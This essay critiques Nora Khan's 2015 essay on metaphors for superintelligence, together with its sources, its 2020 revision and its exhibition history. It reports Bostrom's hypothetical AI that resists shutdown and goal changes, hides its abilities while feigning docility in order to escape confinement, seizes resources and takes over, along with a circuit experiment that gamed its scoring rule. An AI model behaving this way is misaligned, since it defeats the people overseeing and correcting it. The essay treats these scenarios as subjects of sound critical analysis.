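# Nora N. Khan's "Towards a Poetics of Artificial Superintelligence" and the language of AI risk

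## The superintelligence debate that Khan entered in 2015

*Towards a Poetics of Artificial Superintelligence* is an essay by the critic Nora N. Khan about how people picture a machine mind far more capable than their own. It appeared in September 2015 in the first issue of *After Us*, a London magazine edited by Manuel Sepulveda. Khan argued that the usual pictures, robot pets and cyborgs with human feelings, leave people badly prepared for such a machine, and that writers should make new, non-human metaphors for it. She took much of her material from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such a machine could wipe out humanity if its makers got its goals wrong.

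Khan came to the subject from fiction. According to her curriculum vitae, she earned a degree in English at Harvard in 2005, with a historical novel as her thesis, and an M.F.A. in fiction at the Iowa Writers' Workshop in 2008. From 2009 she wrote about video games for the magazine *Kill Screen*, and by 2015 she was writing about digital art for Rhizome, an arts organisation at the New Museum in New York. That year she also held an editorial post at *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. She lists no technical training, and she read Bostrom as a critic would. She was most interested in "how heavily Bostrom relies on metaphors".

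### ASI, AGI, seed AI and the intelligence explosion

Khan defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an intellect that exceeds the most capable people in every field, including social manoeuvring and creative experiment, "by unfathomable degrees". Bostrom defines it more soberly, as an intellect far above the human level in "virtually all domains of interest", a phrase Andy Fitch quotes in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom. Bostrom's definition leaves open whether people could understand such a machine. Khan assumes from the start that they couldn't, and much of her case for metaphor depends on that assumption.

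Khan describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as able to do anything a human can, including learn, reason and improve, and places artificial superintelligence (ASI) one step later. Bostrom also expected the step to be short, and wrote that the train of machine intelligence might not even slow down at "Humanville Station".

A seed AI is an early system that can improve its own design and might grow into a superintelligence. It can start out quite modest, so Khan is imprecise when she introduces it as a small superintelligence, "a few cognitive steps above a person".

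An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability that comes from this kind of self-improvement. Bostrom traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at all such activities could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Bostrom expressed the speed of the process as a fraction, which Miles Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, explains in his review of the book:

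rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. At first human developers supply the effort. Past a "crossover point" the system supplies most of it, so optimization power grows as the system improves. If recalcitrance then stays flat, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth is linear, and if it rises faster, growth slows.

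Much therefore depends on the bottom of the fraction, and in 2015 there was little evidence about it. Brundage cites several doubters. The economist Robin Hanson thought of intelligence as a name for being good at many separate mental tasks. On that view, there is no single place to improve it, and one project would find it hard to get far ahead of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that machines might hit a barrier of growing complexity, which human minds may face too. The researcher Katja Grace looked at whether more money makes a technology improve faster and found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link.

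### How a harmless goal becomes dangerous

Fast growth alone wouldn't make a superintelligence a threat, so Bostrom also needed an account of its goals, which he based on two claims.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means how well an agent achieves its goals, whether or not they are worth achieving. Brundage's example is an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard, which would be bizarre in a person but not contradictory. Khan opens her essay with a similar machine, which may do nothing except count the mentions of "God" in every text ever written. But she writes that the machine "might have chosen" this goal, whereas in Bostrom's account a system's makers give it its final goal, on purpose or by mistake, and the system then has reason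 to keep it.

The reason comes from Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. Certain sub-goals help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals should tend to pursue the same sub-goals. His list includes staying in existence, keeping the final goal intact, getting smarter, perfecting technology and acquiring resources.

Bostrom's stock example is a superintelligent agent that maximises the number of paperclips in existence. He outlined it in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), an interview for his publisher's blog. People might switch the agent off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to stop them, possibly by killing them. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, since an agent with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. And because paperclips are made of matter, it could use the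 atoms in human bodies. None of this requires malice or a malfunction, but the agent must be powerful enough to carry out the plan, and its goal must be to make as many paperclips as possible, without limit.

Bostrom believed that most possible final goals would lead to the same outcome. The example can't support such a broad claim, because one vivid case shows only that this outcome is possible.

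One might hope to avoid these problems by building a more limited machine, and Bostrom sorted the options by how freely the machine acts. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one. A sovereign has "an open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and pursues long-range objectives without further orders. Khan calls these three his "caste system". She leaves out the fourth type in his chapter title, tools, which are software that isn't an agent and probably offer a poet the least material.

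Bostrom doubted that the more limited types would be much safer. A genie, as Brundage puts it, would do what people asked for, not what they later wished they had asked for. Bostrom told Raffi Khatchadourian, who profiled him for the *New Yorker* in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), that "agent-like processes" might be at work inside an oracle. If someone asked an oracle whether a DeLorean could be converted into a time machine, it might start testing hypotheses and end up using a police computer to impound a DeLorean.

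### The children, the sparrows and the owl on the cover

Bostrom made much of this case through metaphors. Khan finds one the most chilling: humanity as a child with no adults in the room, "cradling an undetonated bomb". Her paraphrase isn't exact. Khatchadourian quotes Bostrom's own words, "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb", and Bostrom adds that anyone who holds the device to an ear can hear it faintly ticking. Khan is right about the missing adult, because a longer extract in a review by the writer Calum Chace includes the remark that there is no "grown-up in sight".

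But Bostrom's image has several children, and he rates the chance "that we will all find the sense" to put the bomb down as almost negligible. A single child could put it down, but with several, the danger remains if even one keeps playing. Bostrom's image is therefore partly about coordination, which Khan's version leaves out.

She also mentions the "terrifying owl" on the book's cover without explaining it. The owl comes from a fable at the front of the book, which is printed in full in Bostrom's German edition, *Superintelligenz* (2014). Some sparrows, tired from days of nest-building, imagine how pleasant life would be with an owl to help them, look after the old and the young, and warn them about the neighbour's cat. Pastus, the eldest, proposes sending out scouts to find an orphaned owlet or an egg. (In Khatchadourian's harsher version, the sparrows plan to steal the egg.) Only Scronkfinkle,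 a bad-tempered, one-eyed sparrow, objects, asking whether they should first think about how to tame an owl. Pastus replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, and that taming can wait until they have raised the bird.

The flock flies off to search. Two or three sparrows stay behind with Scronkfinkle to work out how to tame an owl, which is extremely difficult, especially with no owl to practise on. They keep working, afraid that the others will return with an egg before they have an answer. Bostrom gives no ending, and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers. The sparrows want the owl as a helper, and the danger comes from looking for one before learning how to tame it.

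Most of these images are about people. The children and the sparrows stand for humanity, and so do the kids quarrelling on a speeding school bus with no driver, another image from the interview with his publisher. The machine is a bomb or an unhatched egg, and the reader learns nothing about what it would be like. Oracles and genies are closer to characters, but they come from myth and fairy tale. Khan wanted images of the machine itself, and the book has fewer of those.

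Bostrom was ambivalent about figurative language. He told Fitch that his "attempts at poetic wording" were meant to get people to lift their gaze from the plot of soil in front of them. In his next answer, he complained that the future had long been a subject on which people "just make things up because they sound good", and said he was trying to be more precise.

### The hurricane and the *Aeon* article

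Anthropomorphism means attributing human form, motives or feelings to something that isn't human. Bostrom warned in the book that it "encourages unfounded expectations" about how a seed AI would grow and what a mature superintelligence would want. Angela Chen reported in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014) that people tend to imagine such machines as "particularly clever math nerds".

He explained the mistake more fully to Fitch. The word "empathy", he said, combines two capacities, understanding what others think and feel and caring about it. Even people can have the first without the second. Psychopaths are often good at understanding others but unmoved by their pain. A sufficiently advanced AI should understand others very well. Whether it cared would depend on its designers, and Bostrom presumed that it wouldn't unless they had succeeded in making it care.

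Khan took a positive image from an article in the magazine *Aeon* by the journalist Ross Andersen, who had interviewed Bostrom. Andersen told readers not to imagine "a super-smart version of yourself floating above the situation", since impulses like empathy come from human evolution and aren't essential to intelligence. He reported Bostrom's advice to treat an AI as "a primordial force of nature", strong but indifferent, like a hurricane or a star system. Khan quotes the passage accurately, and Gizmodo has the same wording. But Andersen was reporting a conversation and didn't put the phrase in quotation marks as Bostrom's own.

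The comparison conveys the lack of malice well, since a hurricane can flatten a town without any ill will towards it. But a storm doesn't anticipate the flood barriers, whereas the paperclip agent is dangerous largely because it foresees what people will do. Andersen goes straight on to an example that includes this foresight, an AI that plays chess by modelling moves, predicting which will succeed and choosing accordingly. Such a machine is ruthless only on the chessboard, but if its board were the physical world, its makers would have to be very specific about its goals. Khan quotes that part too, but she took up the hurricane and the star system instead, as two of the nine metaphors in her glossary.

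The article appeared in February 2013, about sixteen months before *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014, so Khan's 2020 text is wrong to present it as a review of the book. Her own note to that text gives the correct date, though in 2015 she had called the article "recent". Centauri Dreams' *Bostrom* (2013), a blog post of 27 February that year, discusses the article under the title "Omens", and another post from the same month, *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, calls it new. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, announced the article with its opening lines, in which Andersen describes going to Oxford "last December" to meet him. The hurricane was a remark to a visiting journalist and has less weight than the book's arguments.

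### Two reviews of Bostrom's book

By the time Khan's essay appeared, Bostrom's book was a bestseller with famous admirers. Bill Gates recommended it, and Elon Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", though he conceded to Khatchadourian that the field would one day have to face the philosophical questions.

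Brundage, then at Arizona State University, was among those who took the book seriously. He thought Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis", the idea that people can safely ignore the risks of superintelligence for now. He also thought newspaper critics who kept pointing to the limits of existing AI had missed the point, because making superintelligent systems safe might be hard enough to justify starting decades ahead. But he complained that Bostrom hadn't settled whether an intelligence explosion would happen, and that his policy advice was thin. For instance, Bostrom wanted society to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but gave little guidance on which were which. Brundage's verdict holds up fairly well against the doubts of Hanson and Bengio, because it requires only that the danger be plausible enough to study.

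The doubting review came from Ben Goertzel (2015), who was trying to build superintelligence himself. In *Superintelligence*, a long article that shares its title with Bostrom's book, he agreed with Bostrom on a surprising amount. He expected human-level AI within one or two decades, sooner than most of the experts Bostrom cited, and he too thought the step from there to superintelligence would be short. But he accused Bostrom of exaggerating, along with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in whose earlier writing he found nearly all the book's core ideas. He wrote that the two had arguments that a terrible outcome was possible, but often talked as if they had shown it was likely.

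Goertzel also thought they had mistaken a problem with one design, the reward-maximiser (such as the paperclip agent), for a problem with AI in general. He preferred the "open-ended intelligence" of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who describe a mind as something that organises itself and keeps changing along with its surroundings, and he thought the dangers seemed smaller on this view. This part of his case is weaker, because a different theory of intelligence wouldn't prevent anyone from building a maximiser, and a mind whose goals keep changing isn't obviously safe either.

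His complaint about possibility and likelihood is better, though it applies more to some of Bostrom's readers than to Bostrom's preface. Bostrom warns there that many of his arguments are probably wrong, and admits in an endnote, "I don't know which ones." He also denies arguing in the book that a breakthrough is near. When his publisher's interviewer asked when a machine would become superintelligent, he answered "Nobody knows" and cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century. Khan kept little of this caution, writing of AGI and ASI, "The question isn't whether they are coming, but when."

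## The 2015 essay: nine metaphors and the case for a new language

Khan wrote the essay as a letter to a "Person of Interest, Advanced Bayesian, Future Guard", and she opens it by asking the reader to imagine a mind with almost unlimited memory and access to everything that has ever happened. It can take any form, such as a voice in the air, a ringing bell, or a mile-long stripe of screaming static across the sky. Khan calls the machine "She" for convenience but adds that it is neither she nor he. It might decide to collect images of efficiency, such as armies on the move and gears turning, and cover every flat surface in existence with them. People appear as raw material, including "pods for incubating cures", and as bystanders kneeling at the outer wall of a kingdom that has locked them out.

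### Wang's aliens and the end of the world

Khan turns to the poet Jackie Wang for a way to picture such a mind. In "We Epistolary Aliens", Wang describes a trip to the UFO museum in Roswell, where the aliens disappointed her because they had two legs, two eyes and a mouth. She complains that people inventing a new form of life take the human body, enlarge the head, remove the genitals and subtract a finger from each hand. Her own alien is a shape-shifter, impossibly large and also as small as a full stop. It has the consciousness of fungus, and every night it dies instead of sleeping.

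It also weeps, yearns and empathises. Wang removed the human body but kept many human feelings, and the feelings matter more for Khan's purpose. Bostrom shows why by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky on old pulp magazine covers where a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had drawn an insect and given it a man's desires. Bostrom adds that an AI could be less like people than any such monster, because an alien that had evolved might care about food, injury or offspring, while an AI need not care about any of them.

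Khan thinks novelists have created better images of AI than the museum has. She credits William Gibson, Robert Heinlein, Octavia Butler and Samuel Delany with the best ones, including an overseer like a red giant star and a point in a field that weighs as much as a planet and holds all knowledge. She doesn't say which image comes from which book.

Popular images, by contrast, are "soaked in doomsday rhetoric". Her examples are SHODAN, the rogue computer in the *System Shock* games; Wintermute, from Gibson's *Neuromancer*; the Shrike, from Dan Simmons's *Hyperion*; and the Cylons of *Battlestar Galactica*. She writes that all of them spend a great deal of time on the end of humankind. That description fits Wintermute poorly, since it mostly schemes to merge with another AI, and including it puts Gibson on both of her lists. Khan uses similar imagery herself a few lines earlier, when she pictures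 a malignant hive mind as a silent army of white forms in the misty woods, as frightening as Viking raiders.

Khan takes AI risk seriously. She writes that the arrival of ASI might be an existential catastrophe, and that the future of the species could depend on how well people speculate about it. She expects the machine to be indifferent, neither malign nor benevolent. Her objection that apocalypse is "not a very productive or fun mode" concerns how people imagine the danger, not how likely it is.

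Khan does disagree with Bostrom on one point, saying that the concepts "friendly" and "unfriendly" won't apply to an ASI. Bostrom thinks its makers must avoid building an unfriendly superintelligence, and a good part of his book is about how to build a friendly one. If Khan were right, those chapters would rely on a distinction that doesn't apply to superintelligence.

### Hurricane, architect, sovereign

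The glossary has nine entries, which Khan says she "gleaned or created" from Bostrom's book and the writing around it.

The **hurricane** comes first, and Khan writes about it with the most feeling. She describes an eye up to forty miles wide, winds of 150 to 200 miles an hour, and the blank, serene centre that American military planes fly in to photograph. She writes that a hurricane is nature with a purpose, with a "coded goal" of thermal balance that it reaches regardless of the damage to the towns below. This matches Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence would keep its final goal, and Khan is right that people probably couldn't persuade it to adopt another.

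But as Khan says, people can see a hurricane coming, track it, chart it and prepare. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, they get no such warning, because the AI first goes through a covert phase, when it hides how capable it has become and pretends to be "cooperative and docile". If its makers have shut it in an isolated computer, it may persuade them to connect it to the internet. The hurricane image also leaves out the makers, although Bostrom stresses that humans get to make the first move.

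As **architect**, the ASI designs its own mind, trying out new cognitive structures and rebuilding itself as it learns, which is a fair picture of a seed AI. Khan also has it design virtual paradises for digital workers, with "splendid mountaintop palaces" and an azure lagoon. The palaces come from Bostrom's book, but no ASI builds them there. They belong to an imagined economy of emulations, which are software copies of human brains, and the owners of capital decide how the emulations live. Bostrom offers the palaces as the hopeful version, since virtual scenery is cheap. In the paragraph before, he describes a worker on a steep treadmill whose next break, 49 years away, will also be its death. He doesn't know which version is closer to the truth. Khan leaves out the treadmill and the owners of capital.

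Khan's **sovereign** is a cold judge surveying the people of a valley, a "living set of scales" that decides what is most fair. In her example, a drought leaves a group of people and the animals nearby short of water. The sovereign gives all the stored water to the non-human life, because that life supplies most of the fuel and resources for its own reign. Khan calls the decision amoral rather than immoral.

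Khan describes a judge, but her example shows a machine hoarding resources. Suppose the reservoir can save either the village or the wildlife. A fair judge would compare their needs and might choose either, depending on how much a human life counted against an animal's. Khan's sovereign allocates the water based only on which will yield more fuel. The wildlife will, so the villagers get nothing, however thirsty they are. If they ran the sovereign's power station, the same rule might give them the water.

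Calling a machine a "sovereign" doesn't specify its goal. Bostrom notes that its designers could in principle aim it at whatever is "maximally fair and morally right", and thirst would then affect its choices. Khan concludes that even if people made the sovereign, its choices "have nothing to do with us". But on Bostrom's account, those choices follow from the goal people gave it, as they do for the machine that counts mentions of God.

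### Star system and frontline

The **star system** is Khan's image of power that is remote, immense, and held together by forces nobody can change. Her example is a pulsar, a fast-spinning neutron star, with two dwarf stars in orbit around it, all three balanced by gravity. The image draws on Bostrom's idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be extremely powerful. But Bostrom locates the power "in its brain, not its hands", and his AI might begin with only a screen and one gullible person willing to follow instructions. He also measures power relative to rivals, whereas a star's mass doesn't depend on its neighbours. In his terms, an AI has a "superpower" at hacking, for example, only if it is far better at it than everyone else.

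Khan also tries to quantify the gap, describing the ASI as hundreds of thousands of times more intelligent than a person in this entry and billions of times more intelligent in the opening exercise. Neither number means much. Bostrom argues that hearing an AI had an IQ of 6,455 would give us no idea what it could actually do.

The **frontline** is the vaguest of the nine. It is the place where human inefficiency conflicts with the machine's goals, which could mean all-out war or no war at all. It is also the limit the system races towards, and the line between rival superintelligences. The rivalry comes from Bostrom, who worried about competing projects and competing machines. But his takeover scenario has no front, because after the covert phase the AI strikes everywhere at once, in one version with nerve gas or mosquito-like robots released from every square metre of the globe.

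### Search party and the evolved radio

Khan's **search party** is a trained team that splits up to comb through all available material, tests what it finds, meets at base camp and sets out again in better formation. The metaphor comes from Bostrom's discussion of tools, the type missing from her "caste system". A programmer might specify only what counts as success and leave the software to search for a solution. A powerful enough search might then find one that nobody wanted. The software's plan for carrying out the search might also begin with seizing more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. One commenter in *Superintelligence 16*, an online reading group's discussion of this part of the book, took Bostrom to mean that a strong enough search is "more or less a goal", and asked whether the two are basically the same.

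Khan quotes his remark that open-ended search can produce "completely unexpected sensory capabilities". The remark is based on a real experiment, which *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes in detail. Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor and a resistor, but Layzell used no capacitors. He gave an evolutionary algorithm ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any combination. The algorithm set up each candidate circuit on the physical board, scored its output, and combined the better designs to make the next generation. Because transistors rarely begin to oscillate by chance, he also gave credit for a strong signal, even if it was only noise.

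Ten of the twenty runs produced true oscillators, within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, and the signals held steady for the two milliseconds the test lasted. The printed tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. These circuits satisfied Layzell's scoring rule, but the rule didn't quite match what he wanted.

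Bostrom embellishes the story slightly. He writes that the radio circuit gave the "desired oscillating output", though Bird and Layzell report a weak signal with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. He also says that other circuits "sensed" whether someone had connected an oscilloscope or a soldering iron, which makes them sound watchful, but in the original account they only depended on the equipment. Some circuits used the oscilloscope as part of their wiring and failed without it, and some oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected from the mains.

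Layzell's algorithm had only a score to guide it, whereas a human search party knows what it is looking for and would notice if it had brought back the wrong thing. In Khan's own example, an ASI rounds up a thousand tons of material for wind turbines while people keep out of the way, and it finds what it set out to find. She leaves out the most useful part of the experiment, which is the gap between what the scoring rule rewarded and what the experimenters intended.

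### Agent, swarm, scaffolding

The **agent** has one goal and no attachments, and Khan compares it to a virus because it can copy itself. The term is barely a metaphor, since "agent" is Bostrom's ordinary word for a system that pursues goals. The passage Khan quotes is about an agent that sends self-copying probes into space. At half the speed of light, the probes could reach some six billion billion stars. The virus comparison is wrong in one respect, because viruses mutate. Bostrom's agent would proofread each copy and use error-correcting code so that the last probe had the same goals as the first.

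Khan uses the **swarm** as a metaphor for collective superintelligence, many minds joined into one. She mentions Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, in which a single AI controls the bodies of many soldiers, and she finds insect intelligence alien but recognisable, "like a corporation come to life". The corporation is closer to Bostrom's examples of collective intelligence, which are firms, academic communities and countries. He adds that such a system can solve problems in almost every field and still get the few most important things wrong, for instance by ignoring a risk that destroys it. Khan's swarm acts in perfect unison and never seems to blunder. She also writes that Bostrom "predicts" that the internet could "blaze up with superintelligence", but he wrote only that this seems "at least conceivable".

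**Scaffolding** is the most hopeful metaphor. Programmers stand on it beside the growing AI and set its goals for as long as they can, after which the AI keeps climbing alone. Bostrom uses a similar term, "motivational scaffolding", more exactly. The makers give a seed AI simple temporary goals and replace them once it can represent more complicated ones. The AI doesn't regard its goals as temporary, so it has a reason to resist the replacement, and it may succeed if it has become too powerful by then. Khan's scaffolding rises to a faraway point in the sky instead of coming down when the work is finished, so she doesn't address the replacement of goals that worried Bostrom.

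Her quotation in this entry is misleading too. She cites Bostrom for the idea that an ASI's cognitive frameworks are endlessly "revisable". "Endlessly" is her addition, and the line comes from a passage about a different method, in which the AI learns what its makers value. Bostrom says there that the framework must be revisable while the AI keeps "an essentially unchanging final value", and that how to arrange this is an open question.

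### Four reasons for a poetics

Khan uses "poetics" to mean a deliberate practice of making images for something nobody can describe directly. She gives several reasons for wanting one, and one could be wrong without the others being wrong.

Khan's most ambitious claim is that better metaphors could be "a form of existential risk mitigation", because she thinks people whose language fits the risk will be better equipped to face it. Her precedent is Gibson's cyberspace, where she says reality "fell in step with his imagining". That may show that fiction can supply the words and pictures for a technology, but it doesn't show that anyone handled the technology more safely as a result.

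Her case is stronger on speed and scale. An artificial thought might take a ten-millionth of the time that neurons need to exchange a signal, and she says nobody can grasp such a number intuitively without symbolic language. Bostrom has an image that supports her, though she doesn't use it. He writes that to a mind running ten thousand times faster than a brain, a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet. (A fall of one metre would take about 75 minutes.) The image works because the reader imagines being that mind, which Khan tells people not to do. This suits Bostrom's example because the mind he describes is exactly like a human one, only faster.

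Khan also thinks that imagining a greater mind "could deepen our own cognition", but she offers no evidence for this. She suggests that a poet might speculate about an AI's heart and sentiments, or about what human minds would look like "stretched to their furthest capacities". This exercise is odd for the essay, because a stretched human mind is the super-smart version of oneself that Andersen told readers not to picture.

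Her last reason is that contemplating a vast, amoral system should shift people's mood from surrender to awe and wonder, "and finally, alertness". The step from awe to alertness needs an argument, because awe could just as easily leave people on their knees outside the wall, where the opening exercise put them. In the turbine example, they only have to stay out of the way.

Khan concedes that better poetic language probably won't save people from "being crushed or sidelined as a species", but says that the self should at least carry a flashlight in the dark. This concession is compatible with her claim about risk if the benefit of better language is small.

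### Whether the metaphors pass her own test

Khan hopes that none of her metaphors is anthropomorphic, a word she glosses as "naive". Yet her architects, sovereigns, agents and search parties are people, or groups of people, doing human jobs. She could reply that "hopefully" was a hedge and that she offered only "initial gestures at a very loose glossary" that could grow. A better reply is that she borrows what these people do and mostly removes what they feel, so that the sovereign is cold and the agent "drained of affect". Bostrom warned mainly against unfounded expectations about an AI's psychology, which a job title needn't create. This reply works for the agent, but less well for a search party that is "curious" or a sovereign that starts out caring about fairness.

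The hurricane has the opposite fault, because it has neither a goal of its own nor the paperclip agent's foresight. Khan answers that in calling ASI a primordial natural event she is "hopefully suggesting a mood, an atmosphere". This is a reasonable defence of the image, since the mood of indifference is about right. But it gives up her claim about risk, which depended on metaphors that "actually fit" the danger. A reader who pictures ASI as a hurricane will look for a threat approaching from outside, and won't think to ask whether the helpful system in the laboratory is pretending.

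Khan could defend her metaphors by pointing out that there are nine of them. The agent has the purpose that the hurricane lacks, so a reader who keeps all nine in mind may be better off than one who has only the hurricane. But the glossary doesn't help when two entries conflict. In one, people can chart the superintelligence from a distance, while in another, programmers can stand beside it and set its goals. Those two situations call for quite different preparations.

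The hardest problem is the essay's opening premise that people can't understand an ASI at all. Khan writes that it would work within "cognitive frameworks that we can't access". If so, it is hard to see how anyone could tell that a swarm is "a far more fitting description" of its neural network than any human analogue. She says that metaphors reach what people "can intuit is coming, but can't prove or describe directly". But by her own account, people's intuitions about minds produced the robot pets and the big-headed aliens.

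Khan's case for choosing metaphors carefully is stronger without her claim that an ASI is beyond understanding, because people can judge a metaphor's accuracy only if they can know something about how an ASI would behave. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might be opaque in some respects and still partly predictable. Someone who knows what goal its designers managed to install can predict that it will pursue that goal, and almost any goal gives it reasons to gather resources and resist interference. Judged against these predictions, an agent is a good metaphor for an ASI and a hurricane is a poor one.

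## Reprints, the 2020 revision and use in art writing

Art institutions kept the essay in circulation after 2015. Khan read it aloud at the London launch of *After Us*, and within two years a German curator had included it in two exhibition books. Khan revised the essay in 2020, and a gallery, a small press and a biennial printed the new text. She says on her website that it has been reprinted in ten languages, though her note to the 2020 text lists three translations, into Thai, Spanish and German.

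### Two exhibition books and the "crapularity"

Inke Arns curated "alien matter", an exhibition that ran from 2 February to 5 March 2017 at transmediale, a Berlin festival of art and digital culture. Natalie Schütze translated Khan's essay for the catalogue, transmediale's *alien matter* (2017), which had a print run of 800 in German and English. Arns used the essay again in *The World Without Us* (Arns, 2017), a bilingual book for an exhibition at the Hartware MedienKunstVerein in Dortmund. She and Khan supplied the book's texts.

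The Dortmund exhibition was about what the world would look like without the human factor. Arns said she meant a gradual change, already under way, in which non-human actors populate more and more of the world, rather than a world after a catastrophe. Khan's superintelligence is more abrupt. In her opening exercise, sirens announce it as they would a tornado.

The Berlin catalogue, *alien matter*, moves further from Khan. In its introduction, Arns (2017) wrote that her artists were less fascinated by the Singularity, which she describes as the moment computers take control of everything, than by the "crapularity". Justin Pickard coined that word in 2011 for a future in which automated production fills the world with rubbish, which piles up in your spare room or in one you have to rent from someone else through Airbnb. His formula was "3D printing + spam + micropayments = tribbles that you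 get billed for", referring to the furry creatures in *Star Trek* that never stop breeding.

Arns found signs that the crapularity had already begun. Following the critic Florian Cramer, she pointed to a Twitter feed with 125,000 subscribers that collected failures of internet-connected devices, such as a lift with a crashed Windows screen and a car that updated its operating system while someone was driving it.

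The crapularity and Khan's hurricane both depict technology that has got out of hand, but in Pickard's version people make the gadgets and charge for them, while nobody makes or sells a hurricane. A little later, Arns also offers a grander picture, asking what will happen if AI gets inside things themselves and imagining smart dust and "thinking mucus". Khan's essay fits this part of the introduction better.

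### What changed in 2020

Khan revised the essay for *Atlas of Anomalous AI*, a book edited by the curator Ben Vickers and the writer K Allado-McDowell. The book sets essays on AI among science fiction, dreams and visionary pictures, on the model of the art historian Aby Warburg's atlas of images. The editors put Khan's essay in a section called "Models", along with a Borges story about maps.

The new text was out by October 2020. Creative AI Lab's *Aesthetics of New AI*, a reader from the Serpentine galleries and King's College London, included it for a panel on 9 October. Khan's note, however, gives the *Atlas*, published in November 2020, as its first appearance, and her list of publications dates it to 2021. The Liverpool Biennial's online journal reprinted it after the *Atlas*.

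Many of the changes are small retreats from certainty, as a comparison of Khan's original with Khan's revision makes clear.

| Passage | 2015 text | 2020 text |
|---|---|---|
| Opening exercise | ASI is "billions of times smarter and more capable" than people | "billions of times more capable" |
| Star system | ASI "will be power incarnate" | It "will feel like and resemble a power incarnate" |
| Frontline | There may be all-out war or no war | War is "a common fantasy", and no war is "far more likely" |
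| Scaffolding | AI climbs "the ladder to consciousness" | It climbs towards "a state like consciousness" |
| Gibson's cyberspace | Reality "fell in step" with it | The internet "seemed to fall in step" with it |
| Conclusion | The human self "will be threatened" | It "could be threatened" |
| Hurricane | "can only be prepared for, charted, tracked" | The whole entry is the same, word for word |

Khan became more certain on one point in the 2020 revision. In 2015 she attributed to Bostrom the view that an ASI's cognitive architecture will differ radically from a biological one. In 2020 she asserted this herself and supported it with a note in which Bostrom says only that the architecture "may" be quite unlike a human's.

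Her view of Bostrom's book changed more. In the revision she still calls it urgent and "slightly crazed", but she reads it as "a piece of highly researched science fiction" and counts him among the science fiction authors whose images she builds on. In 2015 she listed his scenario of enhancing people through eugenics without comment, but she now adds that he delivers it "coolly", in the same tone as all his other scenarios.

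Khan credits novelists with the best images of AI, so she doesn't mean "science fiction" as an insult, but it is a loose description of Bostrom's book, which is made up of arguments. Whether he is right that almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources doesn't depend on how well he tells it. The label also causes problems for her own case. She still says that better metaphors could reduce existential risk because they would fit the risks, and she relies on Bostrom's account of those risks more than any other. If his book is fiction, it is less clear what the metaphors have to fit.

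Khan partly avoids this by giving readers a reason to care that doesn't depend on Bostrom's forecast. Even people who find such claims "overblown", she writes, can take them as a challenge to accept responsibility for the systems people have already built. She mentions facial recognition and resource extraction, neither of which appears in the 2015 text. She gives metaphors a second purpose, which is to help "actively construct" the relationships people hope to have with technology.

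A metaphor that describes AI has to match what exists, while one that proposes how people could relate to it doesn't yet. The hurricane doesn't work as a proposal, because people can only prepare for a hurricane and wait. In the 2020 text, Khan asks poets and scientists for "better stories of collaboration with AI", but only one of the nine glossary entries, scaffolding, has people and the machine working together. She invites readers to add to the glossary but doesn't add a tenth entry herself.

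### "Speculation is a political act"

Khan explains the revision in the first of eleven notes. She says Bostrom has become an influential "scenario-weaver and strategist" in Silicon Valley, and that his philosophy often ends in support for global surveillance. She doesn't say which of his writings she means.

Khan then writes of her own essay that in 2015 she "did not make space" for the politics and ethical positions that abstract speculation implies. She now holds that nobody can speculate effectively about technology, even in the remote future, without considering its political and social effects. She concludes that "Speculation is a political act" and that writers should temper wild speculation with an understanding of how it may affect "people on the ground".

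Taken literally, her claim is too strong, because considering the politics of I. J. Good's argument that a machine could design a better machine doesn't make the argument sounder or weaker. Her note is more defensible if read as a claim that anyone who publishes a scenario should think about whom it helps, since a scenario can influence what people fund, fear and regulate whether or not it comes true.

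Khan accepts that speculation doesn't do the work of the researchers and activists who document how AI is used "to cement inequality". But she thinks it offers a way into the debate for most people, who live outside the "war rooms" where others make the important design decisions.

Khan had been moving towards this position for at least two years. In 2018 she taught a course at Hunter College in New York, "Hybrid Criticism in the Age of AI". Its premise, according to her CV, was that people engage passively with computer systems when they accept the language technocrats have designed to describe those systems. Students learned to write criticism that "frames technology as made by people, infused with ideology". That year she also published an interview with Fred Turner, a historian of Silicon Valley, under the title "Silicon Valley Thinks Politics Doesn't Exist". On a podcast, Momus' *Art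 and Technology Criticism with Nora Khan and Mike Pepi*, she and the critic Mike Pepi argued that tools can't be separated from their makers.

### A storm has no maker

Khan's note doesn't mention the hurricane metaphor, but what she taught at Hunter counts against it. Nobody decides that a hurricane should form, so it makes sense to ask when it will arrive and how strong it will be. Someone who pictures an AI system this way has no reason to ask about the company that chose to build it, the investors who paid for it or the customers who bought it, though any of them could have chosen differently.

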